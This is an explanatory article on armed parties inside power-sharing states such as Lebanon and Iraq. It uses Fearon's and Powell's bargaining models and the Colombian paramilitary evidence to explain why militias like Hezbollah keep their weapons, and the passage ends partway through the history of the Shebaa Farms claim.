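# Armed parties that keep independent military force inside a power-sharing state

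## What a power-sharing state is, and what an armed party adds to it

A power-sharing state guarantees its main groups a share of offices, and often a veto, by constitution, pact or custom. The groups are usually religious, ethnic or linguistic communities, and the guarantee exists because at least one of them would not trust a government formed without it. A few such states also have armed parties, which hold seats or ministries while they, or movements they belong to, command fighters the government cannot fully direct. Hezbollah, the Shia Muslim party and militia in Lebanon, is the best-known example. Iraq has several, most of them inside the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), an umbrella of mostly Shia armed groups whose fighters draw state salaries.

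### How power-sharing works

The standard description of a power-sharing state comes from the Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart. In his lecture *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) listed eleven power-sharing settlements, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, including Lebanon in 1943, and argued that they all followed one pattern. The government is a grand coalition that includes every important rival group. Groups receive seats and public jobs in proportion to their size. Each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible, often schools, family law or a territory. Minorities hold a veto, written or unwritten, over the matters most vital to them.

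The elements make up for one another's weaknesses. A group gains little from a seat in the coalition if the others can routinely outvote it, so each group also has a veto. If every group used its veto routinely, government business would stop, so autonomy keeps the most divisive subjects out of the cabinet.

Lijphart also concluded that leaders kept reinventing power-sharing because it was the rational choice when they faced civil strife. Most of the settlements came at moments of great tension, when violence threatened or had already begun, and except in South Africa the negotiators were not copying anyone. The Colombians who made peace in 1958 had never heard of the Dutch settlement of 1917 or the Lebanese one of 1943. If he is right, the threat of force underlies these bargains from the start, since each side accepts its share partly because of what the others could do if refused theirs.

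Scholars call the full four-part arrangement "consociationalism". In *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart warn against equating it with power-sharing, a looser and wider term, though Lijphart himself used the two as synonyms in the 1980s. They also concede that much of the recent literature is critical, and that almost any article on Bosnia or Lebanon will contain a harsh diagnosis of a system that does not work.

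Juon (2020) distinguishes "corporate" from "liberal" power-sharing. Corporate power-sharing rests on government quotas for specific ethnic groups, vetoes for their representatives and ethnically based autonomy. Liberal rules name no group in advance and reward whichever parties win enough votes. A corporate quota stays the same even when a group's votes, numbers or weapons change. Lebanon's system is heavily corporate, while Iraq's mixes the two kinds.

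### The shares in Lebanon and Iraq

Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities. At independence in 1943 Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten bargain, the National Pact, under which the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. That division still holds, but only by agreement. The constitution does not contain it, according to *Lebanon's 2017 Parliamentary Election Law*, published by the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES).

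The division of parliament, by contrast, is set out in writing in the Taif Agreement, the 1989 accord that ended the civil war of 1975–90, reset the sectarian shares and ordered the militias to disband. Until then, Christians had held six seats for every five held by Muslims. The agreement, reproduced in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), enlarged the chamber to 108 seats, split them equally between Christians and Muslims, and divided each half proportionally among its denominations and districts. Parliament approved the change as a constitutional amendment in August 1990 and the president signed it that September, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*. The chamber now has 128 seats, 64 for each side, and Shia deputies hold 27 of the Muslim seats.

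Taif left the three top offices with the same communities but changed their powers. Executive power, including control of the armed forces, passed to the cabinet as a body. The president may chair its meetings but has no vote. Ministers are supposed to decide by consensus, or by majority if that fails, but major issues, including war and peace, the budget, the election law and senior appointments, require the support of two thirds of the cabinet. Any bloc with more than a third of the ministers can therefore stop a major decision. This minority veto is unusual because it isn't reserved for any particular community.

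These arrangements were meant to be temporary. Under Article 24 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's *Lebanon's Constitution of 1926 with Amendments through 2004*, the equal split applies only until parliament passes an election law free of sectarian quotas, and the preamble makes ending political sectarianism a national goal. More than 35 years later, parliament has not passed that law, and the seat shares are now far from the makeup of the population. The last census, in 1932, put Christians at 53 per cent. EUAA's *Country overview*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency, collects recent estimates that put them at roughly 28 to 32 per cent, with Sunnis and Shia at about 30 per cent each. On those figures, the Shia are nearly a third of the population but have about a fifth of the seats. The estimates will remain rough because no government has been willing to hold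 a census that would reopen the dispute over each group's share.

Elections can still move seats between parties of the same community, but in March 2026, with Lebanon at war, deputies extended their own term by two years and postponed the vote due that May, as AL-Monitor's *Lebanon parliament extends its own mandate for two years as war intensifies* (2026) reported. The motion passed by 76 votes to 41, with four abstentions, and all 13 members of Hezbollah's bloc supported it, according to Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* (2026). The balance of seats from the 2022 election therefore remains in force.

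Iraq has divided its political posts by custom since the American-led invasion of 2003. The prime minister is a Shia Arab, the president a Kurd and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab. The parties bargain over the ministries, roughly in line with the seats they have won, and Iraqis call the practice *muhasasa*, or apportionment. The 2005 constitution reserves none of these offices for any community, and its few formal guarantees were partly temporary. Bogaards and colleagues therefore cite Iraq as a case of "consociationalism light", and judge that this arrangement prepared the country badly for democracy.

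### Power that the rules do not hand out

Lijphart's four elements set out how a government should distribute offices, jobs and vetoes, on the assumption that these decide what happens. None of the elements concerns weapons. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of that assumption in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Other bodies may use force only as far as the state permits. The principle that only the state may hold and command military force, or the monopoly on arms for short, comes from this definition.

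Weber attached a history to his definition of the state. In older political orders, he observed, the men who served a ruler often owned their own means of war and administration, so the ruler had to share power with them. The modern state came about when monarchs took those means away and brought them under a single head, a process he thought had gone further in some countries than in others. An armed party looks like a case where the process stopped partway. Its ministers run departments of a modern state, but it keeps its own fighters, arsenal and chain of command, much as a great nobleman did.

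Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish *de jure* political power, which institutions assign to a group, from *de facto* power, which a group gets from money, organisation or arms. In their model, democratisation shifts *de jure* power from an elite to citizens, which gives the elite a new reason to invest in *de facto* power. That investment can offset some or all of the reform's effect, so in the extreme case policy stays the same under a very different constitution.

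This theoretical result about economic elites shows that such offsetting can happen and under what conditions, but not how often. The reasoning doesn't depend on who the elite are. A party that expects to lose under the rules, or whose quota caps what it can win, has a motive to build up kinds of power the rules don't count.

A party's formal share is the seats, ministries and vetoes that the rules give it. Its coercive power is what it could win or block by force, regardless of its formal share. *De facto* power is broader than coercive power because it also includes money and the votes that money buys. A party's formal share and its coercive power can differ greatly. Hezbollah's 13 deputies make up a tenth of the Lebanese parliament, which on its own would suggest a mid-sized party of no special importance.

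### Hezbollah and the PMF

Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded Hezbollah in 1982, during Lebanon's civil war, to spread the Iranian revolution and to fight the Israeli army that had invaded that year, according to Arab News' *What is Hezbollah, the Lebanese group at war with Israel?* Its open letter of 1985 called for an Islamic government in Lebanon and the destruction of Israel. Its support comes overwhelmingly from Lebanese Shia, for whom it runs schools, clinics and hospitals, and most of its money, training and weapons have come from Iran, according to the US State Department. After Taif, its members argued at length over whether to enter politics. According to the research project Mapping Militants, they settled on a party that would work inside the system and also use violence, or the threat of it, as a political tool. The party won eight seats in 1992, and Wilson Center's *Hezbollah's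 Record on War & Politics* notes that the movement kept its arms. It first joined a cabinet in 2005. It held between one and three ministries in the governments that followed, according to Congressional Research Service's *Lebanese Hezbollah*. Together with Amal, the other large Shia party, it dominates Shia representation in parliament and cabinet. Its position in the cabinet formed in February 2025 is weaker and less clear. Congressional Research Service's *Lebanon* (2025) describes several ministers only as "reportedly associated" with Hezbollah or its ally.

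The PMF began in June 2014, when the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, the Iraqi army in the north collapsed, and Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, called for volunteers. Tens of thousands volunteered, mostly from Baghdad and the Shia south. Many joined factions, armed groups with their own leaders and loyalties, that were much older than the PMF. The Badr Organization started in the 1980s as a force of Iraqi exiles fighting on Iran's side against Saddam Hussein. Iran has armed, trained and funded several of the strongest factions, including Badr, Asaib Ahl al-Haq and Kataib Hezbollah (a separate organisation from the Lebanese one). Other factions follow Sistani, and there are also Sunni, Christian and Yazidi units. A 2016 law made the PMF part of the state's forces. Some factions were in politics before the PMF began. Badr's leader, Hadi al-Amiri,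 became transport minister in 2010 and served until 2014. In 2018 an alliance of parties linked to the factions won 48 of the 329 seats in parliament, the second-largest total. Several of these parties belong to the Coordination Framework, the alliance of Shia parties that has led the formation of governments since 2022.

Lebanon thus has one armed party, with a single command. The PMF is a state body rather than a party. It includes fighters from several competing parties and units tied to no party, so a statement that is true of Kataib Hezbollah may be false of another brigade.

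### What does not count as an armed party

A rebel group fights the government from outside, while an armed party belongs to the government and takes part in its decisions about armed groups, including itself. The FARC, a rebel group in Colombia, had an army for half a century but no ministries, so until the peace of 2016 it had little to lose in the capital and few ways to gain anything there except by fighting.

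The Peshmerga, the forces of Iraq's Kurdistan Region, are harder to classify. Iraq's constitution recognises the region and puts its government in charge of its own "guards", so the state has permitted this force, in Weber's sense, and tied it to a territory. The Kurds' weapons are in effect part of their formal share of power. But many Peshmerga units answer to one of the two main Kurdish parties, and both parties have held ministries in Baghdad, so the distinction between a regional force and a party's force is less clear than the constitution suggests. Kurdish politicians can still cite an article of the constitution to defend the Peshmerga's existence, while Hezbollah's leaders have no equivalent article to cite.

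Some militias simply serve the government. Turkey arms and pays village guards to help it fight Kurdish insurgents; they have no bloc in parliament, and the state can dismiss them. On paper, much of the PMF looks similar, with a founding law, a payroll and the prime minister as commander-in-chief. Whether a faction belongs in this category depends on whom its fighters obey when the prime minister and their own leader give conflicting orders, which a state salary does not determine. Integration means moving fighters and weapons from a party's command to the state's. Governments have often announced it when they had only paid the fighters or given them a new name.

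In both countries, leaders set the shares at one moment or let them become custom, and deliberately made them hard to change, because a share that a rival can easily revise does not protect the group that holds it. But an army can grow with foreign money or shrink in a bad war within a few years, without a vote. One partner's military strength can therefore change while the shares stay fixed.

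## Why fixed shares come under strain when military strength shifts

A party's army can grow or shrink a good deal before anyone has reason to reopen the shares by force, because fighting harms every party. How far strength and share can diverge depends on how destructive a fight would be and how fast the army changes. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight when fighting destroys what they could have divided, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several of his answers to one mechanism. Both wrote about sovereign states, which have no court or police above them to enforce a deal. A government that cannot overrule a partner's militia is in a similar position at home, and Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already found the same mechanism in models of civil war and revolution.

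### The shares that both sides prefer to a fight

Wars destroy lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon argues that an explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevented that agreement, not just show that one side expected to gain.

An armed party, A, and its partners in government, together called B, divide a prize worth 1, which stands for offices, budgets and control over decisions. A holds a share s and B holds the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, a rough measure of its coercive power. Fighting also makes A lose an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize.

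A expects p − a from a fight, so it will put up with any share at least that large. B expects 1 − p − b, and will put up with its own share, 1 − s, on the same terms. Rearranging B's condition gives s ≤ p + b. The share therefore holds only while

p − a ≤ s ≤ p + b.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of fighting, so as long as fighting costs something, there is some division that both sides prefer to it. In his example, two people are splitting $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

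Suppose A's share is 0.30 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. Neither side then expects to do better by fighting than by keeping this split, as long as A's chance of winning is between 0.20 and 0.40.

| A's chance of winning | Worth of a fight to A | Worth of a fight to B | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight | What happens to a share of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0 to 0.20 | B gains by revoking it |
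| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.30 | It just holds |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 | It holds |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 | It just holds |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.65 | A can demand at least 0.45 |

When A's military strength is 0.55, A would rather fight than keep its 0.30 share, and B would rather concede than fight. A should end up with between 0.45 and 0.65, and if both sides see the position clearly, they can settle without fighting. When A's strength is 0.10, B holds 0.70 and could expect 0.80 from a fight. B therefore gains by taking back A's share even if A resists, and A can expect nothing from resisting. Hezbollah moved toward this weaker position after its losses in 2024.

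The result depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each side lost 0.30 instead of 0.10, the same share would survive at any value of p up to 0.60. Where people remember a ruinous civil war, shares may therefore last for decades after they stop matching the parties' strength, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence that a crisis is coming.

Rivals may still be able to bargain over offices that cannot be divided, such as a presidency. Fearon thought they could usually settle disputes over thrones and territories by taking turns, paying each other or linking one dispute to another. Powell went further, arguing that even a prize nobody can divide could go to the winner of a lottery with the same odds as the war, so that both sides would avoid the damage of fighting. If they don't do this, the likely reason is that the loser would not honour the result.

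In a power-sharing state, B has many ways to make such payments without changing A's parliamentary quota. It can give A another ministry, a payroll, some contracts or a quiet promise to leave A's arsenal alone. What A receives can therefore change while its formal share stays fixed, and a growing army may lead to side deals well before it leads to constitutional change or war.

### Why the side that expects to lose ground may strike first

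So far the sides have compared accepting a share with fighting at a single point in time. Once they look ahead, they can face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon's main example is preventive war. His model has infinitely many periods and discounts the future, but two periods without discounting are enough to show how the problem arises.

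A's share is still 0.30, and each side's cost of war is still 0.10. A's chance of winning is 0.30 today, and both sides know it will be 0.55 tomorrow. A war today settles both periods, and each side bears its cost only once, so war now is worth 2(0.70) − 0.10 = 1.30 to B.

If B waits, it keeps 0.70 today. Tomorrow A can demand as much as 0.65, leaving B with 0.35, which is what B could then expect from fighting. Peace under the fixed share is therefore worth 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05 to B, less than the 1.30 it expects from attacking today, so B attacks. B would attack even if A took only 0.45 tomorrow, the least A would accept, because B's total would still be only 1.25.

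Suppose A can give up some or all of its share in advance. If A lets B have today's whole prize, B gets 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 and has no reason to attack. A also gains, because peace on these terms is worth 0.65 to it, while war today would be worth only 2(0.30) − 0.10 = 0.50. Giving up 0.25 of its 0.30 would be enough, since that brings B's total to 1.30, as much as B would get from war.

Fixing the shares can therefore cause a war that a flexible deal would avoid. A guaranteed share protects A from B today, but it also stops A from conceding part of that share to keep B from fighting. In practice, some parts of a settlement are harder to change than others. A Lebanese party cannot lend its community's seats in parliament to another community for a term, even if both would gain, but it can accept fewer or less important ministries. Fearon mentions another solution, in which the rising side limits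 the source of its new strength. For an armed party, that would mean giving up a class of weapon or not acquiring it. European powers sometimes did something similar when one of them gained territory and allowed the others compensating gains.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side in this scenario fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Better communication would not help, because both sides already know everything that matters.

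Flexibility has limits. If A's chance of winning were going to rise above 0.60, and A were going to take all it could, even the whole of today's prize would not buy B off. Powell's general condition covers the harder case in which A promises to be as restrained as it credibly can. Write M for what a side could secure for itself by fighting, V for the value of everything the sides have to divide now and later, and δ for the weight they put on the next period. War follows when

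δM(A, next) − M(A, now) > V − [M(A, now) + M(B, now)].

The left side is the growth in A's power from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2 − (0.50 + 1.30) = 0.20, and the condition holds once A's future chance of winning passes 0.80. Between 0.60 and 0.80, peace depends on how the parties would divide the next period's savings.

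When the players are patient and the future is long, a deal can survive only a smaller shift in military strength, because one period's concession counts for little against all the periods to come. Powell shows that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and one side's chance of winning rises once by Δ, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. The same total rise spread over many years may never do so, because each year's rise is too small to meet the condition. A shipment of missiles or a lost war is therefore more dangerous to a power-sharing state than a gradual shift of the same size.

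### Why a promise of seats rarely buys disarmament

Powell applies the condition to two more problems that Fearon had treated separately. One is the advantage of striking first. A side that chooses to talk hands that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The other, which bears directly on militias, arises when the sides bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Fearon's example is the winter of 1939, when Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that each would have preferred to avoid.

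An armed party's arsenal is a bargaining object of the same kind. Suppose A has a share of 0.30 and a 0.30 chance of winning, and B offers to guarantee that share forever in return for most of A's weapons. If A accepts, its chance of winning drops to 0.10. B would then gain by revoking the share, as the first row of the table shows, and A can foresee this before it signs. A larger guaranteed share does not help, because B would gain even more by revoking it. The offer fails even if B is sincere, because A must also consider B's successors. Because of this commitment problem, a militia might refuse to disarm even if it does not want to rule alone.

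Handing over the weapons in stages changes the problem without removing it. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell describes, two states bargain over territory that also affects who would win a war. They never fight as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly, because the gaining side asks for a little at a time and the losing side is always just willing to agree. Fighting breaks out when one concession makes the odds jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell found that if fighting destroys a fixed share d of the prize, it breaks out only after a jump of at least d/(1 − d), which is the same 25 points if a fight destroys a fifth.

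For disarmament, this favours collecting rifles and rockets in stages over seizing a headquarters in one night. At each stage, though, the party that disarms gets only about what it would have got by fighting, and it may end up with very little.

### Buying off an armed partner, or disarming it

Governments have reason to want armed parties disarmed, because their weapons put fixed shares under strain. In the model in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013), a government decides in every period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate its own power. The opposition can accept the offer and let the consolidation proceed, or fight to disrupt it.

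In Powell's equilibrium, the government always tries to establish a monopoly on arms if it has the means to lower what the opposition could get by fighting. Whether it does so peacefully depends on what he calls contingent spoils, the extra income that comes when a monopoly on arms makes the country safer and business picks up. When these spoils are small, the government pays the opposition enough to keep it from fighting and meanwhile weakens it, at the quickest pace that still avoids a war, until it is gone. When they are large, the government tries to defeat the opposition militarily, presumably because buying it off gradually would delay a large gain.

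The second result weakens the hope that the promise of reconstruction and investment will gradually lead a militia to disarm. On Powell's logic, a large enough prize makes the government impatient. His 2006 article describes a related pressure. Maintaining enough force to deter a rival costs money every year, and if this expense is high compared with the cost of a war, fighting may look cheaper. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship.

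In this model, an armed opposition that a government can weaken will disappear, quickly or slowly. Many armed parties have lasted for decades, so their survival needs another explanation. Some governments have no means of weakening their partner, and others may have the means but not want to use them.

### When politicians profit from a militia: Colombia

The best quantitative evidence for that last possibility comes from Colombia. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013), in *The Monopoly of Violence*, start from a governing party that faces re-election in a country where paramilitaries control some of the regions. In those regions the paramilitaries decide how people vote. The party clears them out of a region only if

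γ + φ(θ − m)(R/N) > 0.

Here γ is the direct benefit of restoring state control, such as taxes and security, minus its cost. The governing party's advantage among the region's voters is θ if they choose freely and m if the paramilitaries choose for them. R is the value of staying in office, N is the number of regions, and φ measures how much extra votes raise the chance of winning. When the party does much better under paramilitary control than in a free vote (m is well above θ), restoring order loses it votes, so it may leave the paramilitaries alone even where γ is positive. A government that faced no elections would clear the paramilitaries from every region where γ is positive. On this account, democracy can weaken a government's incentive to establish a monopoly on arms.

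Colombia suits the test because the paramilitaries entered national politics at a known moment. Most of them had joined an umbrella organisation, the AUC, in 1997. In 2001 its leaders met politicians at Santa Fé de Ralito and signed a secret document on "refounding" the country. Acemoglu and his co-authors measured paramilitary presence by attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in each municipality from 1997 to 2001, which they counted from newspaper and police reports. They classed the top quarter of municipalities as high-presence areas. They followed each municipality through the elections of 1991, 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2006 to see whether voting patterns in the high-presence areas changed after 2001.

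After 2001, the Senate vote share of new "third parties", many of which had links to the paramilitaries, rose by about 16 percentage points more in areas with a high paramilitary presence than elsewhere. Their national average before 2001 was about 25 per cent. With controls for poverty, geography, drug crops and older political leanings, the difference was about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006. The researchers found no robust difference before 2001 and no consistent effect of left-wing guerrillas.

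Álvaro Uribe, the conservative who won the presidency in 2002 and 2006, also benefited. By 2006 his vote in high-presence areas had gained about 11 points relative to that of the 1998 winner, Andrés Pastrana, or about 6 with the same controls. Senate lists that drew more of their vote from high-presence areas also had a larger share of their senators later arrested over paramilitary links. That share was about 14 points higher for every additional 10 points of a list's vote that came from those areas.

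It is less clear whether these votes kept the paramilitaries in place. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, in 319 municipalities with paramilitary activity before the 2002 election, a vote share for Uribe 10 percentage points higher was associated with 0.014 more attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in 2003–05, compared with an average of about 0.05 across all municipalities. That estimate is only marginally significant (coefficient 0.14, standard error 0.084). The evidence is stronger for a more specific prediction, that paramilitary votes should matter most to a candidate in places that would otherwise have rejected him. The link between Uribe's vote and later attacks was stronger where Pastrana, who had drawn on similar voters, had done badly in 1998 (coefficient −0.77, standard error 0.357). This pattern did not appear when the researchers ran the same test on the years before the AUC entered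 politics.

The study offers strong evidence that paramilitaries shifted votes, and weaker evidence that politicians spared them in return. Attacks are an imperfect measure of control because a group that nobody challenges has little need to attack, but a second measure based on displaced people gave similar results. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, since voters in these areas could have changed their minds for other reasons. They do not believe that Uribe had a formal pact with the paramilitaries, and he later extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States.

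The mechanism should carry over to power-sharing states, where the exchange may even be simpler. A prime minister who needs an armed party's deputies for a majority would lose their support in the next confidence vote by trying to disarm the party, and nobody has to coerce voters. Acemoglu and colleagues mention Iraq, where Kurdish parties helped keep the government in Baghdad in office while the Peshmerga controlled the streets of Mosul. They also argue that such arrangements are less suited to a group that wants to take over the whole state, because it is a dangerous ally and the government has reason to break any promise to it sooner or later. They think this is why Colombian politicians reached understandings with the paramilitaries and not with the FARC.

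Leaders may have a further motive for leaving power scattered. *The Political Agenda Effect and State Centralization* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2016) argues that a centralised state gives citizens a reason to organise nationally and demand public services instead of asking local bosses for favours. Elites who foresee this may prefer to keep the state weak. The argument is theoretical, with historical illustrations from Britain and South-East Asia, but it fits the common complaint that sectarian leaders need each other's fiefdoms to justify their own.

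### How the results change when the assumptions do

The two-player model treats A and B as single actors, but real parties have leaders who want to keep their jobs, and Powell shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize and A has an even chance of winning. If A acted as one, both sides would prefer any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60 to a fight. Now suppose A has a leader who keeps four fifths of whatever A gets while in charge, but only one fifth after losing the leadership to a rival faction. The leader has a 40 per cent chance of staying on after a compromise and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. By Powell's formula, this leader needs a share for A of at least 0.67 to prefer the compromise, which is more than B would concede. The leader would therefore reject deals that would benefit the party as a whole.

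B also consists of several actors. Most power-sharing governments contain several communities and even more parties, and some of these may privately prefer the militia to each other. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents in an authoritarian state who share the spoils of office according to their power. Two may join forces against the third even though they expect to turn on each other afterwards, and in other cases two fight while the third stands aside. An armed party in a divided cabinet can therefore be safer, or less safe, than its strength against all the others combined would suggest.

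The model also assumes that both sides agree on p, which is a strong assumption when one side hides its arsenal in tunnels. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.55, while B thinks A's chance is 0.30. With costs of 0.10 each, A will accept nothing below 0.45 and B will offer nothing above 0.40, so there is no bargaining range. Talking may not restore it, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving that strength can reduce it. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan could have corrected the Russian estimate only by revealing how it planned to win.

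Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a short fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. Hezbollah's brief seizure of west Beirut in May 2008 could be read this way. But Powell doubts that hidden information explains long conflicts. He cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually knows well enough what the other can do. If they are still fighting, a commitment problem is the more likely explanation.

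Even with good estimates of every variable, the model should not be expected to predict when war will break out. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The bargaining range shows when a settlement is at risk, but many such settlements will survive.

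Neither Fearon's model nor Powell's includes an outside power that arms one of the players, which is their most serious omission for Lebanon and Iraq. Fearon does list the intentions of third states among the things one side may know and the other may not. Suppose a party has a share of 0.30 and a 0.35 chance of winning a fight. If it bears its own costs of 0.10, fighting is worth 0.25 and it leaves the share alone. If a foreign patron covers those costs, fighting is worth 0.35 and the party has a reason to demand more, even without gaining any fighters. The patron may also want things from the party that are unrelated to what is being divided at home, such as attacks on a neighbour, and it can refuse a bargain that the party would accept.

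Foreign support also makes sudden shifts more likely. The strength of an army funded by local taxes tends to change slowly, but an army that depends on another country's money and weapons can lose much of its strength in months if that country goes bankrupt, loses a war or decides to stop helping. But Fearon's commitment problem arises only where no third party can guarantee the agreement, so an outside power that could punish either side for breaking a deal would make disarmament easier. A patron that arms one side is badly placed to do this.

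## How Hezbollah kept its weapons after Lebanon's civil war

When Lebanon's militias disarmed in 1991, Syria had more than 30,000 troops in the country, enough to enforce the deal by punishing any militia that kept its weapons or attacked a disarmed rival. By Fearon's reasoning, such a guarantor should make disarmament easier, and for most of the militias it did. But Syria also wanted a force that would keep fighting Israel in the south, so it exempted Hezbollah.

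### What the Taif Agreement required

The Taif Agreement, formally titled *The National Accord Document*, gave "all Lebanese and non-Lebanese militias," without exception, six months to hand their weapons to the state. The six months would start only once deputies had approved the accord, elected a president and amended the constitution, and a national unity cabinet had taken office. Deputies approved the accord in October 1989, but General Michel Aoun, who rejected it, held out in part of the country until October 1990, and Prime Minister Omar Karami did not form the cabinet until that December. The deadline therefore fell in June 1991.

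The accord gave Syrian forces up to two years to help the government extend its authority. After that, the Lebanese and Syrian governments would decide on pulling them back towards the Bekaa valley in the east. The accord set no date for them to leave Lebanon.

Hezbollah's supporters could base an argument for an exemption on another part of the accord, which committed Lebanon to "all the necessary measures" to free its land from Israeli occupation. At the time, Israel held a strip of the south, which it policed with a Lebanese militia it paid, the South Lebanon Army. Supporters could argue that the necessary measures included guerrilla war, which required an armed group to fight it. This reading is strained, because the accord assigned "confronting Israeli aggression" to the unified armed forces, and the same passage on liberation called for the Lebanese army to deploy along the border.

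### How the other militias disarmed

On 28 March 1991 the cabinet gave the militias until 30 April to surrender their heavy weapons and close their barracks and training centres. *The Demobilization of the Lebanese Militias* (Picard 2019), written in the late 1990s, stresses that the government had not defeated any of the main militias. They complied because of a political bargain that Syrian troops oversaw.

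The three largest militias were Amal, the Christian Lebanese Forces, and the Druze militia of the Progressive Socialist Party (PSP). The PSP gave its heavy weapons to Syria and sent the Lebanese army an inventory. According to Picard, Amal did much the same, but the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reports that Amal's weapons went to the army. The Lebanese Forces sold part of their arsenal to buyers in Armenia and the former Yugoslavia, shipped part to the Israeli-occupied strip of southern Lebanon, and hid the rest in the mountains. Picard found that all the militias kept some heavy weapons, but the general disarmament did remove their checkpoints and end their control of territory.

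Fighters were supposed to get state jobs in return. The three militias put forward more than 36,000 names, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups*, and the government offered to take 16,000, half of them Christian and half Muslim. By October 1993, when the only round of integration ended, about 6,000 had joined the army and other forces, 5,000 of them Muslim. The Lebanese Forces asked for 8,600 places and got a few hundred.

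The fate of the Lebanese Forces looks like an example of the commitment problem. They gave up most of their military strength and soon lost their political position as well. In 1994, after a church bombing that the authorities blamed on them, the government dissolved them as a party, and their leader, Samir Geagea, spent 11 years in prison. But Picard also reports that they kept buying arms and took part in assassinations after the war, which makes the case less clear. Disarming was much safer for Amal, which was favoured by Syria, the guarantor. Amal disarmed with Syria's backing, its members did well in the competition for public jobs, and its leader, Nabih Berri, has been speaker of parliament since 1992.

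### How a militia became a "resistance"

Hezbollah had good reason to fear the Taif accord, which its newspaper warned in October 1989 was a prelude to the "actual annihilation of the resistance", as Middle East Eye recounts. Hezbollah never joined the disarmament talks. It kept its weapons because the presidents of Syria and Iran agreed in Damascus that Iranian-backed forces could stay armed in southern Lebanon. They reached the agreement on 29 April 1991, the day before the cabinet's deadline, after three days of talks, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, April 29, 1991*.

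Israel had held Syria's Golan Heights since 1967. Syria let Hezbollah keep its weapons because guerrilla attacks from Lebanon put pressure on Israel without exposing Syria's own army to a war. Syria was free to do this because Washington and most Arab governments let it carry out the Taif Agreement on its own terms in return for joining the American-led coalition against Iraq.

Lebanese governments then gave a legal justification for Hezbollah keeping its weapons. The accord required militias to disband, but the governments classed Hezbollah as a "resistance" to foreign occupation rather than a militia. Prime Minister Rafik al-Hariri used the term in July 1993 to reject an Israeli demand that the army disarm Hezbollah. The term did not cover Hezbollah's fight with Amal for control of Shia districts, which had lasted from 1988 until the end of 1990. A former Lebanese Forces fighter told L'Orient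 Today that he was relieved in 1991 that all armed factions were on an "equal footing", although Hezbollah and the Palestinian factions were exceptions.

Hezbollah made its exemption from disarmament easier for other Lebanese to accept. Its fighters took their weapons off the streets of Beirut's southern suburbs, returned a barracks in Baalbek to the army and trained in remote valleys. Meanwhile, they became professional soldiers. In 1992 Hezbollah paid them $400 a month, while an army private earned about $250. It received new anti-tank missiles in 1996 and 1997.

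Picard thought Hezbollah would probably disarm once Syria and Israel made peace. This was a reasonable forecast, since Hezbollah's exemption from disarmament depended on Syria's interest in the fighting. But Israel withdrew from Lebanon without a peace treaty, and Hezbollah remained exempt.

### A new reason after Israel's withdrawal

Israel told the United Nations in April 2000 that it would withdraw from Lebanon. On 4 May, three weeks before the last troops left, Lebanon's government informed the UN that it claimed the Shebaa Farms, a small area where Lebanon, Syria and the Golan Heights meet. Israel had captured the farms in 1967 and did not intend to leave them, so if they were Lebanese, Israel would still be occupying part of Lebanon after the withdrawal.

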